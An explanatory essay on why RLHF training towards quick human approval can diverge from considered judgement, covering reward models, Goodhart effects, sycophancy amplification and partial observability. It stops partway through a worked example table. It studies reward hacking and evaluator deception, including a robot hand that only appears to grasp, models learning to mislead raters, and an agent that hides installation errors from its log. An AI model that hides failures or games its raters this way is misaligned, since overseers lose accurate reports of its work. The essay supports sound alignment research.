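# Looking good to human evaluators and being good on reflection

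## Approval given now and judgement after reflection

Developers often train AI systems on human opinion. People rate a system's outputs or choose between two of them, and training then makes the preferred sort of output more common. The method suits tasks that nobody knows how to score by formula, such as explaining something helpfully or writing a tactful letter. A well-known weakness is that raters usually judge quickly and see only part of what matters, so they can approve an output that they would reject if they knew more or thought for longer. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people actually want, study how large this difference between immediate approval and considered judgement gets, what causes it and what training could aim at instead of immediate approval.

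A hypothetical tenant in England wants to move out eight months into a twelve-month contract. It is 2025, before the country abolished fixed-term assured shorthold tenancies in the private sector. She pastes a single clause into an AI assistant, one that lets the tenant end the agreement after six months with two months' written notice, and asks whether she can leave early. The assistant gives a fluent, confident yes and drafts the notice. She reads the reply for two minutes and clicks the thumbs-up. The next day she goes through the whole contract with a lawyer. A condition on a later page lets her use the clause only if she has paid all the rent due, and she has been withholding part of it over a broken boiler. Her flatmate, who wants to stay, signed as a joint tenant. According to *Using break clauses to end fixed term tenancies*, a guide from the English housing charity Shelter, a tenant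 must meet such conditions strictly for the notice to work, and joint tenants must all agree to serve it unless the agreement specifies otherwise. As things stand she cannot leave early, and she would now reject the answer she approved.

The tenant is the *evaluator*, the person who judges an output, though in much of training a model takes that person's place. Her *observed approval* is the thumbs-up she gave when she had two minutes and one clause to look at. Her *considered judgement* is what she thinks of the same answer after the day with the lawyer, when she has had more time, information and help, in amounts that someone could realistically provide.

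*Idealised judgement* is what the tenant would say under stated ideal conditions, such as full information and unlimited reflection. She would then know how a court would read the clause, whether the landlord would have bothered to enforce it, and how the move would have turned out for her. Nobody can fully meet these conditions. A day with a lawyer approximates them, a week with two lawyers might approximate them better, and philosophers disagree about how to define the ideal. *The gap* is the difference between observed approval and idealised judgement of the same output. Either can be more favourable than the other. If the assistant had replied that one clause was not enough to go on, the tenant might have found the reply useless on the day and been grateful for it afterwards.

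A real experiment roughly parallels her first two minutes. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people living in the UK short pieces of legal advice, some written by lawyers and some by a version of ChatGPT, and asked how confident they would feel acting on each. Participants who did not know the source rated the model's advice 7.23 on a nine-point scale and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants gave 7.08 and 6.82. Participants who knew the source rated the two about the same.

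One of the questions came from a tenant whose landlord had verbally allowed a dog and was now threatening eviction under a "no pets" clause. The model answered that spoken consent could count as a change to the contract if there was evidence of it. The lawyer added that this argument fails if another clause allows changes only in writing. A reader with neither the contract nor legal training cannot tell that the model's answer lacks this point. Schneiders and colleagues measured willingness to act on the advice and did not grade its quality, so their half-point difference is evidence only about observed approval. The preferred advice may have been worse, or it may have been just as good and easier to read.

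### How ratings become a training target

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to turn judgements like the tenant's into training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the usual method to InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. Developers start with a language model that has already learned from example conversations to answer a question rather than just continue the text. Evaluators then see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developers collect these choices across many prompts, about 33,000 for InstructGPT.

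With these choices the developers train a *reward model*, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The scores have to predict the choices. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, which remains a common choice for language models:

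$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

If two responses have equal scores, evaluators should be equally likely to prefer either one. If one leads by a point, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. Chess ratings work similarly. Suppose a developer shows many evaluators the confident yes from the tenancy case beside a more careful reply that asks for the rest of the contract, and three in four pick the yes. A reward model that fits those choices exactly will score the yes about 1.1 points higher. That gap perfectly predicts what evaluators choose, but it isn't based on what the contract says.

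In the last step the developers optimise the *policy*, which is the language model itself, seen as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In full, the algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

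The first term is the average score. The second is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model, which limits how far it can raise the score. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is only a proxy, and a policy that optimises a proxy too hard produces outputs that score well for bad reasons. But the penalty only limits how far the policy moves, so if the reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a careful right one, the policy still moves towards the wrong one.

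Lambert describes RLHF as now one of several training stages. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, for example of the answer to a maths problem, replaces the human evaluator. RLHF is now used mostly for qualities that can't be checked this way, especially tone and style.

### Four levels of judgement and the errors between them

"The reward" in RLHF can mean several things, and arguments go wrong when people mix them up. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the automatic score used in training, the rating a person gives under a time limit, and an "oracle" reward that represents what the developers want. In practice, the oracle reward comes from experts without a time limit or from an answer key. Idealised judgement is a fourth level above these three.

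| Level | In the tenancy case | Error between this level and the next |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic proxy | The reward model's score for the yes | Modelling error |
| Time-limited human rating | The thumbs-up after two minutes | Evaluator error |
| Oracle reward | The lawyer's reading of the full contract | Stand-in error |
| Idealised judgement | The tenant's verdict with full information and unlimited reflection | |

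If all four are measured on one scale, the difference between the score in training and idealised judgement is the sum of the three errors. The gap defined above includes evaluator error and stand-in error but not modelling error. The errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a small total does not prove that each one is small.

Modelling error, in which the reward model mispredicts what people would choose, is the one kind that more accurate reward models could remove. More comparisons or a better network will reduce it, in principle to zero. It is also the easiest kind to catch. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarisation system trained on an automatic measure of word overlap. Its summaries scored well but were barely readable, so anyone who looked at them would reject them.

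Evaluator error is different, because a reward model that predicts ratings perfectly also predicts the mistakes in them. The exception is random mistakes, which average out over many comparisons. Christiano and colleagues assumed mistakes of this kind, with an evaluator answering at random 10% of the time. Mistakes that evaluators share don't average out. If most tenants like a confident answer and none of them can see the later pages of the contract, collecting ten thousand ratings instead of ten only measures the same error more precisely.

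In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues found that people judging computer programs mostly wrote a couple of simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. They therefore built an automatic score that checked only whether a program passed its two easiest tests. This score predicted the evaluators' verdicts better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. To reduce the gap between approval and correctness, developers have to improve the ratings themselves, by giving evaluators more time, more information or better help, and then train the reward model on the improved ratings.

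Stand-in error remains even then. Experts can all overlook the same thing, and an answer key can settle a narrow question when the person needed help with a broader one. The oracle and the evaluator are also usually different people. This hardly matters for whether the notice is valid, because the tenant would accept the lawyer's reading once she followed it. It matters more for whether to risk moving out anyway and negotiate with the landlord, where the lawyer might say no and the tenant, with the same facts, might reasonably say yes. A better reward model cannot reduce this error, and no one can measure it directly, because there are no records of idealised judgements to compare against.

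### Answer keys in place of idealised judgement

To measure the gap between approval given now and judgement after reflection, researchers need a substitute for the reflective judgement. A substitute is easiest to defend for questions whose right answers people can establish with enough time, so researchers use those. A person who thought such a question through with full information would presumably endorse the right answer, so an answer key can substitute for that person's judgement.

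Wen and colleagues compared evaluators' judgements with answers and tests that people had prepared without a time limit. For reading questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), three to five people had settled the right choice, and the evaluators had three minutes. For programming problems, people had written an average of 34 tests each, and the evaluators had ten minutes. The study's main result, that RLHF raised approval but barely changed correctness, assumes that these answers and tests are correct. That is fairly safe for the reading questions but a little less so for the programs, because a program can pass every test and still contain a bug.

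Only some legal questions have answer keys. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) contains yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, such as whether a landlord can evict a tenant for failing to dispose of waste, or whether court records of evictions are public by default. A researcher can look up the answers and mark an assistant right or wrong. It is harder to check whether our tenant's notice would be valid, because that depends on her contract and her flatmate. There is no answer key for what she should do about her housing, which depends on her savings, how much she minds a quarrel, and what else is for rent.

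Much of what people ask of assistants is like that last question. Lambert gives the example of someone who is panicking about a presentation the next day. A blunt reply tells them to practise and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run and then rest. Evaluators can pick the reply they like, and RLHF will train the model towards their choice, but there is no answer key to check that choice against. A researcher can approximate considered judgement by asking the same person again a week later, or by giving them more help before they judge. This is useful, but it only compares one human judgement with another. So the firmest measurements of the gap come from tasks with checkable answers, and any claim about its size in open-ended advice is an extrapolation. Wen and colleagues think their findings could carry over because the same human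 weaknesses are at work, which seems plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

### Where the concern comes from, and why it needs no deceit

In a December 2014 essay, Paul Christiano, later the first author on the 2017 paper on human preferences, wrote about approval as a target for AI. He described an agent that estimates how highly its human overseer would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length", and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. His definition already separated quick approval from considered approval. He also noted that an overseer might rate an action highly because he does not understand it, and that an agent maximising his approval might find and take such actions.

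The 2017 work showed that quick approval can be a very good training signal. Evaluators watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually within three to five seconds. In OpenAI's announcement of the results, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers then spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand and got a clumsier backflip. On some tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that training on human choices beat training on the task's true score, perhaps because people rewarded useful progress along the way.

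The same announcement describes a case that people in the field still cite. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it "only appeared to be grasping it". Evaluators approved because this looks like grasping on a flat screen.

A policy of this sort can "trick the evaluators", as OpenAI put it, without any plan to trick anyone. The policy begins by moving at random, and some of its movements happen to put the hand in front of the object. An evaluator prefers the clips in which this happens, the reward model learns to score that position highly, and training makes it more frequent. No part of the system needs to represent the evaluator or what she can see. The tenant's assistant could come to answer yes in the same way, because yes is a natural reply to a clause that reads like permission, and people tend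 to prefer it to a request for more documents.

Wen and colleagues call the behaviour they study unintended sophistry because the developers used an ordinary training method and did not set out to make a misleading model. In several earlier experiments, by contrast, researchers had deliberately prompted or trained models to mislead. The gap between approval given now and judgement after reflection does not depend on whether an AI system could come to deceive people on purpose.

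The researchers fixed this particular problem with the robot hand by drawing thick white lines into the scene, which gave evaluators the depth cues they had lacked. They did not change the reward model's design.

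## Why selecting for approval widens the gap

Training makes approved behaviour more common, whatever earned the approval, and that is how the robot hand learned to hover in front of the object. The same process works as a general argument:

1. Observed approval contains errors, meaning that it differs from idealised judgement of the same output.
2. Some of these errors make a worse output look better than a better one.
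3. Selection favours whatever raises approval.
4. So selection favours outputs whose approval is partly error, and the gap is wider among them than among outputs in general.

Selection means any procedure that favours high-scoring outputs, such as RLHF. A simpler example is *best-of-N*, in which a developer draws N outputs from a model, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the procedure favours high scores over what the starting model would have produced anyway. A developer raises it by increasing N in best-of-N or by weakening the KL penalty in RLHF.

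Hardly anyone disputes that approval contains errors, and Wen and colleagues found plenty in evaluators' verdicts on programs.

Whether evaluators' errors favour bad outputs depends on the pattern of the errors. If every evaluator scores every output one point too high, the ranking doesn't change and selection picks the same outputs. The ranking also stays the same if evaluators understate every difference, giving excellent answers a seven and terrible ones a four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a reward as misspecified when it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outputs. The tenant's mistake is harmful in this way if she would have passed over a careful reply that asked for the whole contract.

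Selection favours whatever raises approval, almost by definition. The procedure receives a score, and a point earned by a confident tone counts as much as one earned by getting the law right. But selection can only act on outputs the model produces. If a model never gives a confident yes when shown only one clause, the tenant's tendency to approve of such answers does no harm.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from these claims alone. If the evaluators who mute differences also make a few small random mistakes, their favourite outputs will usually be better than they look, because muting lowers the ratings of the best work. Selection produces overrated outputs only if higher-rated outputs have, on average, more error in their favour. This always holds when errors are independent of quality, and it fails mainly when muting is the largest error and the others are small.

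The pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People more often quote the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives an example in a comment on Richard Ngo's *Why I'm excited about Debate* (2021). Early search engines ranked pages by how often they contained the search term. This worked for omelet recipes as long as people weren't writing pages to rank highly, since pages that mention omelets a lot tend to be about omelets. Once a high ranking was worth money, spammers filled sales pages with the word "omelet". Word counts had tracked relevance only among the pages that existed, not among all the pages that somebody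 could write.

### A model with normal errors

A small model shows how much of the winner's approval is error. Let $J$ be the idealised judgement of an output and $E$ the evaluator's error, so observed approval is $A = J + E$. Assume that $J$ and $E$ are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average output has $J = 0$, and one point is one standard deviation of quality.

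A developer draws N outputs and keeps the one with the highest $A$. The largest of N standard normal draws averages about 1.54 for N = 10, 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. $A$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the chosen output's expected approval is $\sqrt{2}$ times these numbers. Because $J$ and $E$ contribute equally to the variation in $A$, each accounts on average for half of that approval.

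| Outputs drawn | Winner's approval $A$ | Winner's quality $J$ | Winner's error $E$ | Quality if the developer could select on $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Quality rises down the table while the gap, which is $E$, grows just as fast. A developer who picks the best of 1,000 gets an output far better than average, but half of its apparent advantage would disappear on reflection. So a widening gap does not by itself mean that selection does harm. Yudkowsky uses the same model but gives the error ten times the variance of quality. An output that scores 11 then has an expected quality of 1 and an expected error of 10. He writes that the best-looking outputs are still better than average but "not as good as they look".

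Each extra unit of quality also takes more draws than the last. Going from 10 draws to 100 adds about 0.7 points of quality, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.5.

Real reward models behave surprisingly like this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, had a large reward model of 70 billion parameters stand in for human raters and label up to 300,000 pairs of responses. They trained much smaller reward models on those labels, optimised against the small models, and measured the result with the large one. Over the starting policy, the gain followed

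$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows and $M$ is the number of comparisons. This formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The square root is what one gets from picking the best of many independent normal draws, and the $\log M$ is a ceiling. Once $K$ passes it, further optimisation follows the small model's mistakes and brings no more real improvement.

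This experiment treats the large model's score as the truth, so the error it studies is modelling error. Aouad and colleagues also added random noise to the labels, but they did not test mistakes that most evaluators share. The experiment therefore supports the shape of the normal model but does not show that human error has that shape.

### When quality stalls or falls

Normally distributed errors are mild because very large ones hardly ever happen. An error above six points is over a million times rarer than one above three. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are much more common, and doubling the size of an error might make it only eight times rarer.

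The most likely way for an output to reach a very high score depends on the tail of the error distribution. If quality $J$ and error $E$ are both normal, a score of ten probably comes from about five points of each, because five points of both is far more likely than ten points of either alone. If quality is normal but error is heavy-tailed, the score probably comes from one very large error on an output of ordinary quality.

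*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selecting harder can erase the gains from milder selection. Suppose a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold and keeps raising the threshold. If quality and error are independent and error has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the remaining outputs falls back toward the average for all outputs. If error is independent but has thin tails, like those of a normal distribution, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit.

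The KL penalty does not solve this problem. If one in a million of the starting model's outputs gets a freak score of 10,000, a new policy could produce such an output once in every hundred responses and otherwise behave as before. Its average score would be about 100 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.08, less than half the divergence from picking the better of two outputs. Quality would barely change, because the other 99 responses would be as good as before. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed error, some policy can reach any average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. They don't claim that training would find such a policy, and they think it more likely that score and divergence would both keep growing.

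Kwa and colleagues tested how heavy the tails are in practice. They used a public reward model to score 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. They also searched directly for strings of tokens with very high scores. The best they found were so improbable under the chat model that using one in 1% of responses would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is decent evidence of thin tails, although the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings. It is also limited to reward models' scores, and human evaluators' errors could be distributed differently.

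Thin tails guarantee improvement only if error is independent of quality. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, evaluators err only on middling outputs, those within one point of average quality. These errors are normally distributed, average zero at every level of quality, and vary more widely than quality itself. At extremely high scores, overrated middling outputs therefore outnumber outstanding ones. The winner's expected quality ends up no more than one point above average, however hard the developer selects.

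Some such dependence probably explains the result of a 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which had the same design as the later one by Aouad and colleagues. As the researchers optimised against the small reward model, the large model's score rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or declined. Independent errors with thin tails would not produce a decline. Kwa and colleagues suggest that optimising for high error brings out features that are bad by the true standard.

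Selecting for approval can also lower quality from the start. As long as all the distributions are normal, the winner's expected quality is $\rho\, m_N$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $J$ and $A$, and $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. In the table $\rho$ is about 0.71. If it were −0.3, the best of 100 outputs by approval would be about 0.75 points worse than an average output. A negative correlation is plausible where the truth is unwelcome. For example, when tenants ask whether they can leave early and most of them can't, the replies that please them most will tend to be wrong.

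*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) groups these outcomes into three cases. More selection pressure still improves quality in the benign case, stops helping in the weak case and lowers quality in the strong case. In the models the paper covers, the outcome gets worse as the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's.

### How training reweights the starting model

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive exact formulas without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. They study sycophancy, a system's tendency to endorse what a user already believes when an accurate answer would not, but their theorems apply to any trait of an output.

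They begin with the RLHF objective, in which $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. If training finds the best possible policy for this objective, that policy is

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{t\, r(x,y)}}{Z_t(x)}, \qquad t = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

Each response's probability under the starting model is multiplied by $e^{t r}$, which grows exponentially with its score $r$. The *tilt strength* $t$ measures optimisation pressure. Dividing by $Z_t(x)$, the average of $e^{t r}$ over the starting model's responses, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

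Suppose that 20% of a starting model's replies to questions like the tenant's are a confident yes, and that these replies score exactly one point higher than the rest. At tilt strength 2, each yes gains a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.39$ over the other replies. Its new share is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 7.39}{0.2 \times 7.39 + 0.8} \approx 0.65$$

so the confident yes goes from 20% of replies to about 65%. At tilt strength 4 it reaches 93%. A lead of only one point means that more than a quarter of evaluators' choices went to the other reply, yet strong enough training nearly eliminates it.

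The general rule covers any bounded quantity $g$ that depends on the response. For a yes-or-no trait, $g$ is 1 if the response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ under the new policy is the starting model's average of $g\, e^{t r}$, divided by $Z_t$. Subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves a covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{t r}\right)}{Z_t}$$

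So a trait becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{t r}$ among the starting model's responses. In the tenancy example, dividing the covariance of 1.02 by $Z_t$, which is 2.28, gives the increase of 45 percentage points.

Under light pressure, $e^{t r}$ is close to $1 + t r$, and the change is roughly $t$ times the covariance of $g$ with the score $r$. This makes the argument at the start of this section precise. If the score is observed approval and $g$ is the error $E$, light pressure widens the gap exactly when error and approval are positively correlated. If $g$ is instead quality $J$, light pressure lowers quality exactly when quality and approval are negatively correlated. Both conditions can hold at once, but only the first holds in the table above.

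Strong pressure can reverse the effect of light pressure, because $e^{t r}$ gives the highest scores more weight as $t$ grows. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few responses can then decide the outcome. For example, suppose a trait occurs in 20% of responses. Of these, 99% score half a point below responses without the trait, and 1% score five points above them. At tilt strength 0.5, the trait shrinks to about 18% of responses. At strength 1 it grows to 34%, and at strength 2 to 98%. A developer who tested only with light pressure would conclude that training reduces the trait.

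Best-of-N has a similar formula. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than $y$. A response becomes the winner if the other $N-1$ draws all score below it, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$ when there are no ties. The change in the average of $g$ is therefore

$$N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right)$$

If a confident yes always outscores any other reply, picking the highest-scoring of five replies raises the share of confident yeses from 20% to 67%, about the same effect as a tilt strength of 2.

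A trait that the starting model never shows, or always shows, has zero covariance with anything. Selection amplifies traits but doesn't create them, and a bad trait's high score must come from the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace that score to bias in evaluators' choices and derive a penalty on agreement to cancel it. The best-of-N formula is exact, but their formula for RLHF assumes perfect optimisation, which real training only approximates.

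### Whether a good predictor must exploit mistakes

Yudkowsky's comment about the search engines also contains a thought experiment about approval. An AI system produces sentences, and after each one a listener rates from 1 to 100 how good, valuable and useful it seemed. To set aside more dramatic dangers, Yudkowsky assumes that the system makes no long-term plans and can't seize the rating button. It only looks for the next sentence that will get the highest rating.

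He thinks it fails anyway. People's ability to tell good arguments from bad ones evolved alongside the arguments other people could think up, so it should hold up only against arguments found by about that much searching. A system is useful in this setting if its sentences get higher ratings than a human's would, which means it searches harder than a human does. If it searches hard enough, he concludes, "it will break the brain behind it".

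Yudkowsky's analogy is computer security. A program can run on ordinary input forever without revealing a flaw that an attacker finds by searching for it. The analogy makes it plausible that human judgement has such weak points, but it doesn't show how much search it takes to find them. His near-certainty applies to "sufficiently strong" search, and the practical question is whether any given system searches that hard.

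Yudkowsky makes a related claim in item 20 of his "List of Lethalities", a catalogue of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill people. He argues that human raters make predictable errors, so the model that best predicts their ratings also predicts their errors, and that perfectly maximising those ratings would kill the raters. The claim about killing is much more controversial than the claim about prediction.

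In an online dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a participant called Eli asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be a catastrophe, when people would lose only some value in the places where it is wrong. His correspondent agrees that an approximation is harmless if it is roughly right everywhere. But he thinks human ratings are wildly wrong about some kinds of outcome, and that a strong optimiser steers towards exactly those. Eli isn't sure that this covers every case. He gives an ordinary failure as an example: at twenty, he made the number of pages he read per day his target and drifted towards lighter books.

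They also disagree about what training would produce. A capable system might have both a good concept of what people want and a good model of how they rate. Eli's correspondent expects the model of the ratings to guide its behaviour, because training rewards high ratings even when they differ from what people want. Eli replies that crude exploitation, such as forcing raters to press the thumbs-up button, would get terrible ratings during training. Eli also suggests that the system might learn to follow a simpler rule, like not hurting people, before it has any detailed model of its raters.

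But he sees a difficulty with his own reply. The system has to generalise from examples of forbidden stabbings to a rule against hurting people, or it might treat a knife with a different handle as an exception. If it generalises so far that it treats every example as evidence about the raters, however, it will pursue high ratings instead of following the simple rule.

The gap can widen even if trained systems don't generalise far. How far they generalise is an empirical question that this exchange cannot settle, and it bears mostly on what a powerful system would do in situations unlike its training. The harm comes from optimising a policy against predicted ratings, not from predicting evaluators' mistakes, which a developer could even use to warn them. By the reweighting formula, this optimisation makes outputs that benefit from a mistake more common in proportion to $e^{t r}$, whether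 or not the system has a concept of raters. So Yudkowsky is right that strong optimisation against human ratings exploits their errors, as long as the starting model sometimes gives outputs that benefit from them, but showing that the result is lethal requires a good deal more.

### Keeping the pressure low

One reply is that nobody has to search that hard. Underneath Yudkowsky's comment, a commenter called Ofer describes a version of this idea, in which developers train a system to perform at roughly human level and then run many copies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives the idea some mathematical support. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a proxy will bring about catastrophe unless the proxy holds an enormous amount of information about the true goal. Under another result in the paper, called Goldilocks' Law, some proxy improves on the present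 state of affairs if developers limit the agent's capabilities enough, however little information they can convey about the true goal.

Limited pressure also makes training less sensitive to small errors in the reward. If two responses are nearly tied, a policy that always picks the higher-scoring one can switch completely from one to the other because of a tiny error. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for keeping its choices varied, removes these jumps but makes the policy more random. The reweighting formula also avoids them. At tilt strength 2, an error of 0.01 in one response's score changes its odds against another by about 2%.

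Aouad and colleagues give a limit on how much pressure is safe, measured as KL divergence. The limit grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data allows only about 2.3 more units. But the limit protects only against modelling error. If evaluators share a mistake, a higher limit lets the policy move further towards it.

This reply has two other limits. In the normal model, the gap is already over a point at the best of ten, so low pressure keeps it small but doesn't remove it. Lower pressure also improves the system less. Ofer himself adds that getting a network to perform at human level in an aligned way may be a much narrower target than getting it to achieve the highest rating. Ngo accepts Yudkowsky's argument and hopes to strengthen the judge instead, by having AI systems debate in front of a human so that people can reliably evaluate more complex arguments.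 He expects this to fail eventually too, but perhaps only after it has helped researchers find a better method. Others object to optimising an evaluator's output at all.

### Relying on the usual correlation

In the normal model, people mostly approve of good answers, so selecting for approval mostly selects for quality. This probably explains much of the success of RLHF. But the correlation between approval and quality describes the outputs a model usually gives, and it may not hold for the unusual ones that selection favors.

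*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability under the starting model | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare and poor | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Among the starting model's outputs, reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88, which would satisfy most developers. An output picked at random has an average acceptability of 0.74. Choosing the highest-reward output of four raises this to 0.84, since the reward mostly separates good outputs from mediocre ones. Choosing from a hundred lowers it to 0.47, because a sample that large almost certainly includes the rare output, which has the highest reward whenever it appears.

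The correlation can also differ from one question to the next. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Corrections scored higher on average for most prompts, but agreement scored higher for roughly 30% to 40%. When the researchers then used best-of-N to select among another model's responses, increasing N made the selected responses agree with the false belief more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the others.

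## What evaluators cannot see

Evaluators would still make some of the errors that selection amplifies even if they reasoned perfectly. An AI agent that installs software may run dozens of commands, while its user sees only a short log at the end. She can interpret every line correctly and still approve a botched installation, because the log lacks the line that would have warned her. This is *partial observability*: evaluators see only part of what the system did or caused. It also explains why evaluators misjudged the robot hand, which they saw only on a flat screen.

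Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does under this condition. In their model the policy has access to everything that happens in a run, $s$, while the evaluator sees only some observations of it, $O(s)$. Each run has a true value $G(s)$, which is what she would give it if she saw everything. Since she doesn't, she considers every run $s'$ that could have produced what she saw and averages their values, weighting each by how probable she thinks it is. This average is the run's apparent value:

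$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $B$ stands for the evaluator's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as if she had seen everything. It therefore fits the reward model to apparent value and trains the policy to produce runs that look best to her on average.

Apparent value minus true value is the part of the gap that comes from hidden facts. Lang and colleagues call it overestimation error when it is positive and underestimation error when it is negative. They compare the policy that RLHF produces with the policy that is truly best, and define two failures:

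- *Deceptive inflation* means that the RLHF policy has a higher average overestimation error than the best policy, and also a higher average apparent value.
- *Overjustification* means that the RLHF policy has a lower average underestimation error than the best policy, and also a lower average true value.

Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, illustrated deceptive inflation and overjustification with childhood chores in a podcast interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A boy who would rather be outside engages in deceptive inflation if he sweeps dirt under the couch so that the house looks cleaner than it is. It is overjustification if he carries his broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents see him working while they try to watch television. The parents learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and they miss part of their programme.

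### Hiding an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has installed a computer's graphics drivers and can now try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on the graphics card. A successful installation earns 10 points and a failed one loses 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. The user dislikes this, so a hidden failure loses 6 points. A success appears in the log whether or not the agent adds the instruction. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time.

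If the log contains nothing about CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent stopped after the drivers, which is worth 0, or hid a failure. She gives each explanation a 50% chance, so she values such a log at −3.

| What the agent does after the drivers | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | −3 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 2 | 3.5 |

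The best policy logs its errors, but RLHF selects the one that hides them because, to the user, a failure appears to score −3 when hidden and −5 when logged. She overestimates the selected policy by 1.5 points on average, but would not have overestimated the best policy.

The evaluator isn't especially gullible. With these numbers, RLHF would favour open logging only if she blamed more than five in six silent logs on hidden failures. Like the robot hand, the agent can fool people without planning to. Emmons told Filan that the definition leaves out what goes on inside the agent on purpose.

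Strong suspicion of silent logs can also lead RLHF to train the wrong behavior. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, but the user believes that 90% of silent logs hide failures. Stopping then looks worth −5.4 to the user, while an openly logged attempt looks worth −3.5, which is its true value. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt the installation. This is overjustification, and the user loses an average of 3.5 points per run because of it.

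### Paying to be seen

A second example shows more directly how making work visible can hurt the user. The agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success earns 5 points and failure loses 1. If the installation fails, the log always shows it, but a success leaves no trace unless the agent turns on detailed logging. The user doesn't want to read the details, so detailed logging takes away 1 point. The installation again succeeds half the time, but she thinks there is only a 10% chance that a silent log means a success.

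| What the agent does after Python | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tries NumPy with normal logging | 2 | −0.25 |
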